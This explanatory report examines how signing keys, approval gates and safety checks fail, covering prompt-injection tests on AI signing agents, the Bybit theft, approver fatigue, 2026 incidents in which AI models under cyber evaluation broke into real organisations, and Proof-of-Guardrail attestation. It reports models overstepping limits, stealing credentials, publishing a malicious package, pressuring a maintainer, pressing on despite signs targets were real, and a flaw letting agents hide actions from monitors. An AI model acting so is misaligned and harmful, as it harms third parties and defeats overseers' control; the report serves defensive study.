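The thief who forges ACP tokens needs a copy of the root key. A hardware keystore, such as ACP's security module, a smart card or the TPM chip in many computers, prevents copying. An intruder in the firm's systems may still use the device, but only until the firm shuts them out, whereas a copied key works until the bank receives notice that it has been revoked.

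A key that cannot leave its device can still sign something its holder never intended. If the bookkeeping firm lets its agent request signatures, a forged invoice can lead the agent to request a signature on a payment to a thief. The device signs because the request is well formed and arrives through an open session. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a component whose authority is misused in this way.

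Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, designed a system around this problem. They assume that hostile text in a document or in a dishonest server's tool description may manipulate the agent, that the agent may request signatures nobody wanted, and that its host may have forged the details of its session. They do not consider a compromised operating-system kernel or physical attacks on the device, so they trust the machine that runs their checks.

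### Five layers between the request and the key

Suppose the owner has checked a payment order for 400 euros and wants the agent to have it signed. The request passes through five layers:

1. The operator registers the agent in advance, with its public key and the tools it may use. An unregistered program cannot open a session.
2. For each conversation, the agent receives an encrypted token containing its identity, its permitted tools, a maximum number of signatures, an expiry time and the user's exact request. The system fixes the request before the agent reads anything from outside, so a forged invoice cannot rewrite it.
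3. A program applies fixed rules. The tool must be on the list and the signature allowance must not be used up. If the operator has registered a fingerprint of the document, the submitted document must match it. This layer also marks the session as tainted if the agent has fetched a web page.
4. A second language model, the judge, compares the user's request with a short description of the action, including the file's name and size but not its contents. The judge can block the request. Otherwise, a person must approve it if the session is tainted, the judge is unsure, or nobody registered a fingerprint.
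5. The device signs the document and returns only the signature.

The third layer protects the 400-euro order. If a forged invoice leads the agent to submit an order for 4,000 euros instead, the fingerprint will not match, and the program will reject the order in less than a millisecond. This works only if the operator, or the program that starts the agent, registered the right fingerprint before the agent read the invoice. The agent has no tool for registering fingerprints. If the owner registers the wrong file by mistake, the program will accept it. If the owner asks the agent to "pay whatever is due", no document exists yet to register, so a person has to decide.

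The operator must also close other routes to the key. Ordinary programs such as Git can use the device directly, skipping the first four layers, so Sambrook and Sovio require separate keys for people's own tools and for the agent. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (Porechna, 2026) describes a similar weakness in devices that hold a complete key and sign only after several approvals, because whoever takes control of how the key is used can sign alone.

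### What the tests measured

Sambrook and Sovio adapted AgentDojo's injection method to signing tasks and ran it on three models, which they had told to follow every instruction. For the protected runs, they registered the fingerprint of the right document beforehand.

| Attacker's goal | Succeeded without the checks | Succeeded with all five layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a different document | 16 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
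| Sign an extra document before the real task | 2 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Read out the private key | 8 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

In the first two rows, the agent used the keystore even in the unprotected runs. Attackers therefore obtained 18 unauthorised signatures in 108 attempts without extracting a key. In the third row, the unprotected agent had access to a key stored in an ordinary file. The keystore version had no such file, so its zero result follows from the design. Most of the tests used a software emulator of a keystore, so they provide no evidence that a physical chip resists extraction. The system also passed its functional tests on a real TPM, but the researchers did not repeat the attacks there.

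The protected system completed all ten legitimate tasks that the models attempted. It also rejected all 80 direct attempts to replay, forge or alter a session or exceed its signature allowance.

The results are less reassuring when nobody has registered a fingerprint. In one test, a poisoned tool description told the agent to have another file signed. Without protection, the attack succeeded in 86.7 percent of trials with one model and in every trial with another. With protection, it never succeeded. The judge approved all 264 signing requests, but each then waited for a person's approval, and the system refused it when nobody answered. In the test of legitimate work, the software approved such requests automatically, and it would have approved the attacks too. The zero success rate therefore assumes that a person would have refused the requests, which the experiment did not test.

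The judge cannot replace that person. It stopped all 60 attempts when the user had asked for "contract.txt" and the attacker substituted "appendix_b.txt", but none of 60 when the attacker's file was named "contract_v2_final_approved.txt". Sambrook and Sovio treat this as a central finding and advise operators never to rely on the judge alone.

The extra layers add little delay at low volumes. Once the system had warmed up, a signature took about 10 milliseconds on the emulator and 350 on the TPM, and the judge added roughly a second. In the load test, a single agent using the TPM waited 1.3 seconds on average, even without the judge. When 20 agents shared the device, the average wait rose to 31 seconds and 67 of 100 requests failed, mostly because sessions expired or ran out of signatures. A firm that signs a few payment orders a day would hardly notice the delay, but the design does not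 suit a busy automated service.

### Three valid signatures at Bybit

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which involved no AI agent, shows that people who approve signatures can be deceived too. On 21 February 2025, Bybit was moving ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, from a reserve account to one it used for daily business. A smart contract, a program stored on the network, controlled the reserve and executed any instruction that had three valid signatures. Staff prepared the instructions in a web application from another company, Safe, and signed them with hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys.

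In its first statement, Bybit (2025) put the loss at more than 400,000 ether and related tokens, worth over $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) gives about the same sum and attributes the theft to North Korea.

The signers approved a change to the program that controlled the account, believing it was a routine transfer. The change gave the attackers all the money in the account. According to Benzinga, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said publicly that every signer had seen the correct recipient on a page from Safe's genuine web address.

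The false page came from Safe's systems. On 27 February, Bybit (2025) announced that attackers had used a Safe developer's credentials, and that two outside forensic firms had found no sign of a break-in at Bybit. Bybit had an interest in this conclusion, but its announcement also cites Safe's admission. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), published on the day of the theft, suggested that the attackers had compromised the signers' devices, but the later investigation did not support this.

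*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) examines the altered code. The code left the application working normally except when Bybit's signers used the reserve account. When they did, it replaced the instruction just before sending it to the hardware wallet, and afterwards restored the original details on the page. The signers could not have detected the switch from the page or its web address.

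The signers also had the wallet's own screen to check. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Zhou, who signed last, said he had not checked the details there. Some hardware wallets can display the fields of such an instruction, which would have let a signer see that the recipient was wrong and the amount was zero. The operation type had also changed, from an ordinary call to one that runs another contract's code with the account's own powers.

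Even a careful signer could not have told from the screen what that code would do. The rest of the instruction was a long string of digits, and decoding it would have shown a function misleadingly named "transfer". Rivas and colleagues add that Bybit had signed a legitimate instruction of the same unusual type in January. Signers using a wallet that could not display the fields could not check the instruction at all.

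The smart contract enforced its rule correctly. Nobody had copied a key, so better protection against copying would have made no difference. Requiring three approvals added little because all three signers relied on the same web page. The public record proves that three keys signed those particular bytes, but not that the signers understood them. An auditor who wants to know what the signers meant to approve needs other evidence, such as a record of what their screens displayed.

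### How closely people look

Most people who approve an agent's actions probably check them no more closely than Zhou did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. As Anthropic says, most prompts probably concern safe commands, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness.

A better measure is how often people stop a dangerous command. The blog Hyrax reports that testers in Anthropic's study caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 percent. Their catch rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The lower rate may be more relevant, because an attacker who controls the agent can wait for the approver to tire. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. These figures need independent confirmation,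 because the account is second-hand and Anthropic was using the study to promote the classifier.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, done as ordinary work by 400 people who each reviewed such code repeatedly. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines. Their approval rate for code written by people fell over the same period. The agents' code might have improved, although the typical size of the changes stayed the same. The study does not show how many of the extra approvals were mistakes.

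Fatigue also leads people to switch the check off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that users' review of actions contributed to 105 of the 290 problems with agents and files it examines. In 80 of those 105, users had let the agent act without asking. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent. A user interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent continued another way. A hijacked agent could wear down its approver in the same way, and Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge that their prototype does not limit the number of requests it sends to a person.

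### What would have helped

An approver needs a display that the requester cannot alter. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, a phone provides this display for an agent's requests, and CertiK recommends a second device for checking cryptocurrency transactions. But Bybit's signers already had a separate display in their wallets, so the approver must also be able to understand from the display what they are approving. Agents' permission prompts often don't make this clear. As *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains.

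A useful display would therefore translate the instruction into its effect, for example "replace the program that controls this account". The translating software becomes part of the trusted computing base, and it must work on the same bytes that the key will sign. Before an earlier theft from Radiant Capital in 2024, staff simulated the transactions but did not discover the deception, according to CertiK. One possible reason is that the simulation used the details on the screen instead of those sent to the wallet.

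Software can also check the decoded action against a policy, which avoids the problem of tired approvers. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit could have run this check as an internal service. The attackers submitted the signed instruction themselves, and the smart contract accepted signed instructions from anyone, so a service that only monitored transactions could have raised an alarm but not stopped the theft. To stop it, the service would have had to control one of the three required signatures, or the smart contract would have had to enforce the policy.

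Rivas and colleagues also propose a simpler smart contract that can only make transfers. Such a contract would have stopped the attack even with all three signers deceived, because no number of signatures could have changed its code. The attackers could still have tricked the signers into an ordinary transfer to the wrong account, so the contract would also need a list of permitted recipients.

Sambrook and Sovio suggest extending the fingerprint check to payments made by AI agents. The owner would commit to a recipient and an amount before the agent reads the invoice, and the gate would block any other payment. Matching payments would need no approval, so people could give more attention to payments that nobody could specify in advance.

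*Let the Agent Do It?* proposes stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for large or irreversible actions, and a compulsory delay would go further. A delay alone would not have been enough to stop the Bybit theft. The New York Times' *A US$1.5bil hack* (2025) recounts that Bybit's finance chief phoned Zhou with news of the hack thirty minutes after Zhou had logged on to approve the transfer, but by then the attackers had taken control of the account. During a one-day delay there would have been no theft to notice, so someone would have had to examine the waiting instruction, on a readable display that Safe did not control, and have the power to cancel it. The bookkeeping firm could arrange something similar with its bank, which would hold any large payment to a new recipient for a day and phone the owner to read out the account number and the amount.

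## When the operator makes a mistake (the 2026 evaluation incidents)

Bybit's signers approved the wrong instruction because intruders had deceived them. An operator can also lose control of an agent without any intruder, by being wrong about what its own network allows. Several organisations made this kind of mistake in 2026 while testing how dangerous AI models are.

Testers often use a capture-the-flag exercise to measure how well a model can break into computers. The model receives a made-up scenario and has to find a piece of secret data, the flag, on another machine in a simulated network. The testers switch off the filters that normally block hacking to see what the model can do without them. That leaves the network boundary as the main control. In this report's terms, the boundary is the gate, and whoever configures it is the gate operator.

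### An open connection that nobody knew about

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The security company Irregular had supplied the environments. The prompt told each model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Both companies believed this, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between them and Irregular.

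In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package before PyPI's security software removed it about an hour later. One of those systems belonged to a security firm, and the model used credentials from it to enter the firm's database. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

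None of the models had to defeat the boundary, so a stronger sandbox with the same open connection would have made no difference.

The earliest of these incidents dates from April. Anthropic began looking for such incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations that day, had identified all three incidents by 24 July, and began notifying the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it had reached by the time of the announcement had noticed nothing.

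In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found more runs with internet access. One contained a fourth break-in that the earlier search had missed, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search from 141,006 transcripts to about 481 million. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

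### A false statement in the prompt

The operators' mistake also affected the models' behaviour, because the prompt repeated it. In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to the models' false belief that their targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that they acted recklessly.

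The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the run separately to copies of the model, and the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems. But in the original run, the model clearly drew that conclusion in its written reasoning after only about 1 percent of its actions. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mentioned the possibility more often but went ahead about as often as before. Only a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

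A reminder of the exercise's limits worked better, but only briefly. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40 percent when three more of its own turns followed the reminder. These figures come from partly simulated replays of a run that had already gone wrong, so they may not apply to a fresh one. They still show why an instruction cannot replace a gate such as a closed network port, which stays closed however many turns have passed.

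The wording of the prompt matters too. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access" (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). If someone leaves the connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

Anthropic acknowledges that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its new rules for testers who use models with reduced safeguards require an isolated environment with no internet access by default, and a check of that setting before every evaluation. Testers should also confirm that the exercise can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for other routes. A monitor configured with the exercise's limits should alert a person and end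 any run that exceeds them.

Anthropic added a second gate to its own evaluations, a classifier that blocks an action before it runs if the model is trying to escape or has unexpectedly obtained internet access. In the Mythos 5 case, it would have had many chances to intervene, because the model reached the real internet at about action 30 and published the package at around action 1,400.

When Anthropic tested several monitors on the old transcripts, its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor should therefore use network data, which the agent's explanations cannot change, to determine whether a connection is real.

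### One role, two companies

Anthropic and Irregular split the gate operator's job in these evaluations. Anthropic supplied the model and told it that it had no internet access, while Irregular supplied the environment that was supposed to make this true. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers normally check that a fictional company's name does not belong to a real one, but this time they missed a little-known website. The model's instructions gave the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network. In most runs the model stayed inside that network, but in a handful it targeted the real website.

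Other customers had the same problem. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular evaluation, and that OpenAI acknowledged a similar case. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about such incidents, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the environment was meant to be isolated but a misconfiguration gave the models internet access.

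Irregular says that some evaluations need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. Its staff may therefore not have seen an open connection as a fault, while Anthropic had no reason to expect a connection at all. Irregular now plans to document each exercise's settings and agree on them with the customer. This should prevent misunderstandings, but it won't reveal a setting that differs from the document. Either company could have found the open connection by trying to contact an outside server from inside the environment before the exercise began.

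Several AI companies used the same supplier, Irregular, so a mistake there could affect them all. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes this as a problem in the evaluation supply chain. Irregular was part of each customer's trusted computing base, whether or not the customer had listed it. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that every evaluation should leave a "receipt", modelled on the records software teams keep of which version ran, how it was configured and who approved it. If a supplier discovered a faulty setting months later, each customer could check whether its runs had used it.

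Without such records, outsiders have to compare conflicting accounts. Irregular traces the public disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular has not said how many incidents there were in total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents.

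### Wider permission than the operators intended

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in July. Unlike Anthropic and Irregular, AISI knew that its agents could reach the internet. It had allowed access so that they could download tools, and had arranged for the developers' filters to be off. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

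In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

To help distinguish the two kinds of mistake, let C be the set of actions the configuration permits, B the set the operator believes it permits, and I the set the operator intends to authorise.

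- In Irregular's environments, C was larger than B. The internet was open and the operators thought it was closed.
- At AISI, C equalled B but was larger than I. The operators knew the internet was open, but they meant it for downloading tools, not for contacting strangers.

Testing the connection compares C with B, so it would have exposed the mistake in Irregular's environments but not the one at AISI. To find AISI's mistake, somebody has to write down I and compare it with C. For AISI's exercise, the written I might have been a list of the sites that hold the necessary tools, and the network could then have blocked connections to all others. The front-door policy that omitted the evidence of a resident had a similar problem, but in AISI's case nobody had written down the intended limit.

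AISI says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. C had not changed, but the agents could do much more with it. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber exercises. The task also had errors. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise within the intended limits, but agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions.

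The agents in AISI's evaluation acted between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general monitoring of outgoing traffic, not a system designed to watch the evaluation, and it came only after the agents had acted. The monitoring still worked much faster than Anthropic's later search of transcripts, probably because someone was watching the traffic while the exercise ran.

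### Why the counts give no error rate

The published counts lead to very different ratios:

| Count | Runs in which agents attacked or overstepped | Runs or transcripts examined | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,501 |
| Anthropic's second search | 7 | About 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Irregular's estimate | Not published | Not published | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
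| AISI's exercise | 10 | 122 | 1 in 12 |

Anthropic's two ratios differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, mostly because the second search included a huge number of transcripts unrelated to hacking. None of the ratios measures how often operators make mistakes, which would require knowing how many environments were supposed to be closed and how many actually were. None of these organisations has published a count of correctly configured runs.

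Counting only incidents would also undercount operators' mistakes. If an operator leaves internet access open and the model solves the exercise inside the simulation, nobody outside is harmed and the mistake may go unnoticed. Anthropic found various misconfigurations in its own test environments that models had used without compromising any outside system, but it does not say how many.

### Components missing from the trusted base

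In July, agents that OpenAI was testing left an isolated environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The environment depended on shared infrastructure that the agents could reach. That infrastructure was part of the trusted computing base because its failure could break the isolation.

A component can also become part of the trusted base because another one has failed. Irregular's fictional company shared its name with a real one, which would not have mattered in a properly closed network. Once the connection was open, the name led the model to a real victim. An operator listing its trusted components should therefore ask what is safe to ignore only while each boundary stays closed.

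### The operator as sole witness

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the organisations that caused them. On 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that the company had not released the logs he had requested. He also asked whether it could now confirm that there were only three incidents. A week later, Anthropic disclosed the fourth. It also published the Mythos 5 transcript, which lets outsiders check its interpretation of that run, but not whether its search missed other incidents.

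Casar also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual outgoing traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. An operator can have evidence of a problem without acting on it. The letter cites OpenAI's report on its own July incident, in which OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team had noticed unauthorised communication between agents in late May but had not escalated it.

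Those affected may wait a long time to be notified. In the breach of Australia's Medicare system, which involved OpenAI's models, the access occurred on 18 June and the notification came 84 days later, on 10 September. Such a delay includes both the time the operator takes to discover the access and the time it then takes to report it. Anthropic took up to about three months to discover the incidents it found in July, but it began notifying the victims three days after identifying them. A legal deadline for reporting would shorten only the reporting time. Shortening the discovery time requires someone other than the operator to have evidence and a reason to look at it.

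The organisation that an agent enters often has such evidence. Its access log can record the visit on the day it happens, as the State Department's mail log did in the Microsoft case. Working out who is responsible is harder. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, found traces of AI agents in its records, including test edits and hundreds of thousands of data queries. Willison could offer only a "best guess" about which group of agents had left most of them.

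AI companies could make this easier by publishing the network addresses that their training and evaluation systems use. If OpenAI had published such a list, and Medicare's administrators had compared it with their access log every day, they could have spotted the access by 19 June. This assumes that the log recorded the access and that the traffic came from a listed address. One of AISI's agents used an anonymity network, so this comparison would have missed it. The useful evidence there was a record of traffic leaving the operator's own network. An internet provider or other outside party could also keep such a record, so that others besides the operator could notice such traffic.

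According to a report that Willison quotes, OpenAI added monitoring after the Medicare breach so that staff can immediately intervene and stop training. This may prevent or shorten the next breach, but OpenAI is still the only party watching for one.

### What an outside auditor could find

Independent auditors, such as those under Illinois' SB 315 from 2028, would be another witness, but what they found would depend heavily on how they worked. Suppose an auditor had read a random fraction f of Anthropic's 141,006 transcripts, six of which contained attacks on real systems. The chance of missing all six would be about (1 − f)^6. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the auditor would have to read 39 percent of the transcripts, or about 55,000. The auditor would also have to recognise the attacks among thousands of runs in which the model was supposed to be hacking something. Irregular notes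 that the attacks usually came late in a run, after hundreds of turns.

Testing the environment would have been far easier, because a single attempt to contact an outside server could have revealed the open connection, even in a run where the model never used it. But an annual test would miss a connection somebody opened the following week, and an audit limited to Anthropic's own systems would not have covered Irregular's.

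AISI's mistake would have been harder to find. Its settings were deliberate and, as AISI says, common practice in the field. An auditor checking whether staff had followed procedures would have found that they had. To find the mistake, the auditor would have had to ask why the procedures allowed an agent that needed to download a few tools to reach the whole internet.

METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, each sent a researcher to audit OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the system. An auditor who had only read the logs would probably have missed it, because the logs would not have included the hidden actions. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws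 affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this. They published only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from it, and the groups were not allowed to disclose whether it had.

The terms of access limit what an auditor can tell the public. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They state that Anthropic removed nothing. For METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data and could still redact material, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on what was redacted.

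METR's investigation of the four break-ins has broader terms. Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information, initially for eight weeks. Preparing material for METR led Anthropic to find the missed transcripts before the review had properly begun.

Even broad access has practical limits. When Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access in October, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". They would have to choose what to read, and the operator's staff would know the systems much better. The transcripts may also be unreliable. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that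 7 percent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. An auditor therefore needs to check transcripts against records from other sources, such as network logs or the affected organisation's own files.

Auditors can make the same mistakes as operators. In a security update from August, METR (2026) reports that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, a claim that rests on METR's own word. METR also reports that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. An operator that gives an auditor deep access adds the auditor's staff and computers to its trusted base. OpenAI limited this risk by having the visiting researchers use devices that it issued and that never left its premises, so the researchers had to rely on OpenAI's computers to examine OpenAI's systems.

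## When the operator may be lying (Proof-of-Guardrail)

In the 2026 incidents, operators were wrong about their own systems. An operator can also tell users that a safety check is on when it knows the check is off. Suppose the bookkeeping firm offers its agent to clients as a chat service and advertises that a well-known, published program screens everything the agent does. That program costs money to run and sometimes blocks useful answers, so the firm has a reason to drop it. A client who sees only the chat can't tell whether the firm has done so.

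*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent's developer as the adversary, who may skip the promised check or run an altered version of it, out of malice or neglect. The relying party is a user who cannot inspect the machine. The developer has a legitimate reason to refuse an inspection, because the agent's prompts may be a trade secret, so the proof has to work without revealing them.

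Jin and colleagues call the published check a guardrail. It can screen the user's input, the agent's tool calls and the final response. When it screens tool calls, it acts as a gate.

### How a user checks an answer

The developer rents a machine from a cloud provider and sets up a TEE on it, also called an enclave. The guardrail runs inside the enclave as part of a public program, the wrapper, and every input, tool call and response passes through this program. Attestation then takes five steps:

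1. When the enclave starts, the platform computes a fingerprint, or hash, of the code loaded into it. This value, the measurement m, changes if anyone alters a line of the wrapper or the guardrail.
2. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent. The platform has already taken the measurement by then, so m reveals nothing about the agent.
3. The user sends a request x. The agent drafts a response, the guardrail screens it, and the wrapper releases the result r.
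4. The wrapper computes a second hash, d = Hash(x, r), and passes it to the platform. The platform signs a document containing m and d with a key that the developer cannot reach.
5. The user receives r and the signed document and checks three things. The signature must lead back to the platform's published certificate, m must equal the measurement of the published code, and d must equal the hash that the user computes from x and r.

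The platform signs whatever value the program passes to it as d, regardless of what that value represents. The user can rely on d only because m identifies a public program, whose code anyone can read to confirm that it computes d from the screened response.

Jin and colleagues used AWS Nitro Enclaves to build the system for OpenClaw agents running on GPT-5.1. They simulated one kind of tampering against each of the user's checks.

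| User's check | What it excludes | Simulated tampering | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | A document that the developer wrote or edited | One byte of the document changed | 100 of 100 |
| Measurement | A genuine document from a program without the promised guardrail | A line of guardrail code changed | 10 of 10 |
| Hash of the exchange | A genuine document that belongs to another answer | The response changed | 100 of 100 |

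These results confirm that the software compares the right values. They provide little evidence that the system would resist a capable attacker, who would look for something the hashes do not cover.

Proof-of-Guardrail's Telegram demonstration has such a gap because the signed document covers the agent's response but not the user's question. In the demonstration, a user with $20,000 in savings asks whether to put all of it into a newly launched cryptocurrency, and the agent advises against it and offers a proof. A dishonest developer who controls the chat could instead ask the agent whether to build up an emergency fund, obtain a screened "Yes, that is a sensible plan", and show the user that answer, which would pass all three checks.

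The full design closes this gap by hashing the question together with the answer. Even then, the three checks alone would accept an old answer to an identical question, so a careful user could add a random word to each request.

### What the proof costs

Running inside the enclave made the system about 25 to 38 percent slower, which Jin and colleagues attribute to encryption and network proxies. In one test, the agent took an average of 2.8 seconds to respond inside the enclave, compared with 2.1 seconds outside it. A guardrail that checks facts by searching the web took 20.4 seconds instead of 16.0. Individual times varied widely, so the percentages are approximate. Creating a proof took about 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took about 5.

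The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary instance that can run OpenClaw. Most of the difference comes from memory, because the enclave has to hold the guardrail's whole software environment, including an operating-system kernel. Over a 730-hour month, the bill would be about $140 instead of $8. A firm that handles clients' money could easily afford this, but the developer of a free chatbot might not want to pay it.

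### A valid proof of a weak check

One of the guardrails in the experiment was Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. On examples from ToxicChat, a public dataset, it recognised 54% of unsafe items (a recall of 0.54). The other 46% would pass with a valid proof that the guardrail had run.

The published figures also allow an estimate of how much a user learns from a pass. Of the items that Llama Guard classified as safe, 13 percent were in fact unsafe. It passed 89 percent of the safe items and 46 percent of the unsafe ones. If u is the share of unsafe items in the test data, then

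0.46u / (0.46u + 0.89(1 − u)) = 0.13

which gives u ≈ 0.22. A pass therefore lowered the chance that an item was unsafe from about 22 percent to 13 percent. That is a real improvement, but probably much less than a user would expect from a cryptographic proof.

A malicious developer can do better than these averages because the guardrail is public. The developer can run a private copy, try different wordings of a misleading answer until one passes, and then write the agent's secret prompt to make the agent use that wording. If each wording had an independent 46 percent chance of passing, at least one of five would pass with probability 1 − 0.54^5, or about 95 percent. Different wordings of the same lie are unlikely to be independent, but the developer can also use each refusal to improve the next attempt. Keeping the guardrail secret would make this harder, but then users could not know what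 the measurement represented.

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. The gap between the two is narrower for a fixed rule. A program that enforces a 500-euro limit blocks every payment above it, so proof that it screened a payment that went through also shows that the payment was within the limit. The client still has to judge whether 500 euros is the right limit.

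### Where the trust went

With a valid proof, the user no longer has to take the developer's word that the guardrail ran, but must instead trust AWS to measure the code correctly and protect the signing key. Jin and colleagues argue that this adds no new organisation to trust because the developer already uses AWS, though it may well be new to the user.

The proof also depends on services outside the enclave. In the experiment, Llama Guard ran elsewhere, and the wrapper called it through OpenRouter, a service that gives programs access to many models. The measurement therefore covered the code that requested a verdict but not the model that produced it. If the outside service returned "safe" for every request, the proof would still be valid. The wrapper can verify that it is connected to the genuine service, but the user must decide whether to trust that service.

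The wrapper's code must also have no bugs that let the developer's agent run commands in the enclave. The agent enters after the measurement, so such commands might switch off the guardrail without changing m. Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept only prompts, not programs, from the developer.

Finally, the user needs to know which measurement is correct. A skilled user can compute it from the published code, but most people will compare it with a number on a website. If the developer controls that website, the developer chooses both the program and the number. In a security review of Intel's TDX, a TEE for whole virtual machines, Google accepts that customers may delegate this verification but says they "must ultimately own that decision". Intel has proposed services that would translate measurements into properties a user can understand, but its proposal doesn't specify who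 would run them. Jin and colleagues expect researchers and users to agree over time on which guardrails are best practice.

A correct measurement is of limited use if nobody can examine the code behind it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes this problem with the start-up software of Google's protected virtual machines. Google signs the software's measurements but does not publish its source code, so a customer can confirm that the software is Google's but would have to reverse-engineer it to learn what it does.

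### When the operator owns the hardware

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers broke the guarantees of TEEs from Intel and AMD. In some cases they forged attestations that passed standard verification.

Intel said the first of these attacks fell outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and that it did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of software flaws. It added that an integrity feature in some newer processors gives extra protection against one type. When researchers extended the attacks to newer machines, Intel kept the same position in its statement *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD took the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and announced no mitigations because physical attacks were out of scope.

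How much this matters depends on who has physical access to the machine. A developer who rents an enclave from AWS cannot touch the hardware, and only AWS can issue a Nitro attestation. The Ritual employee points out that Nitro gives no protection against an AWS insider with physical access, and argues that it isn't a hardware TEE because it doesn't encrypt memory. But the user in Jin and colleagues' scenario suspects the developer, not AWS, so it is still useful that AWS controls the hardware and attestation.

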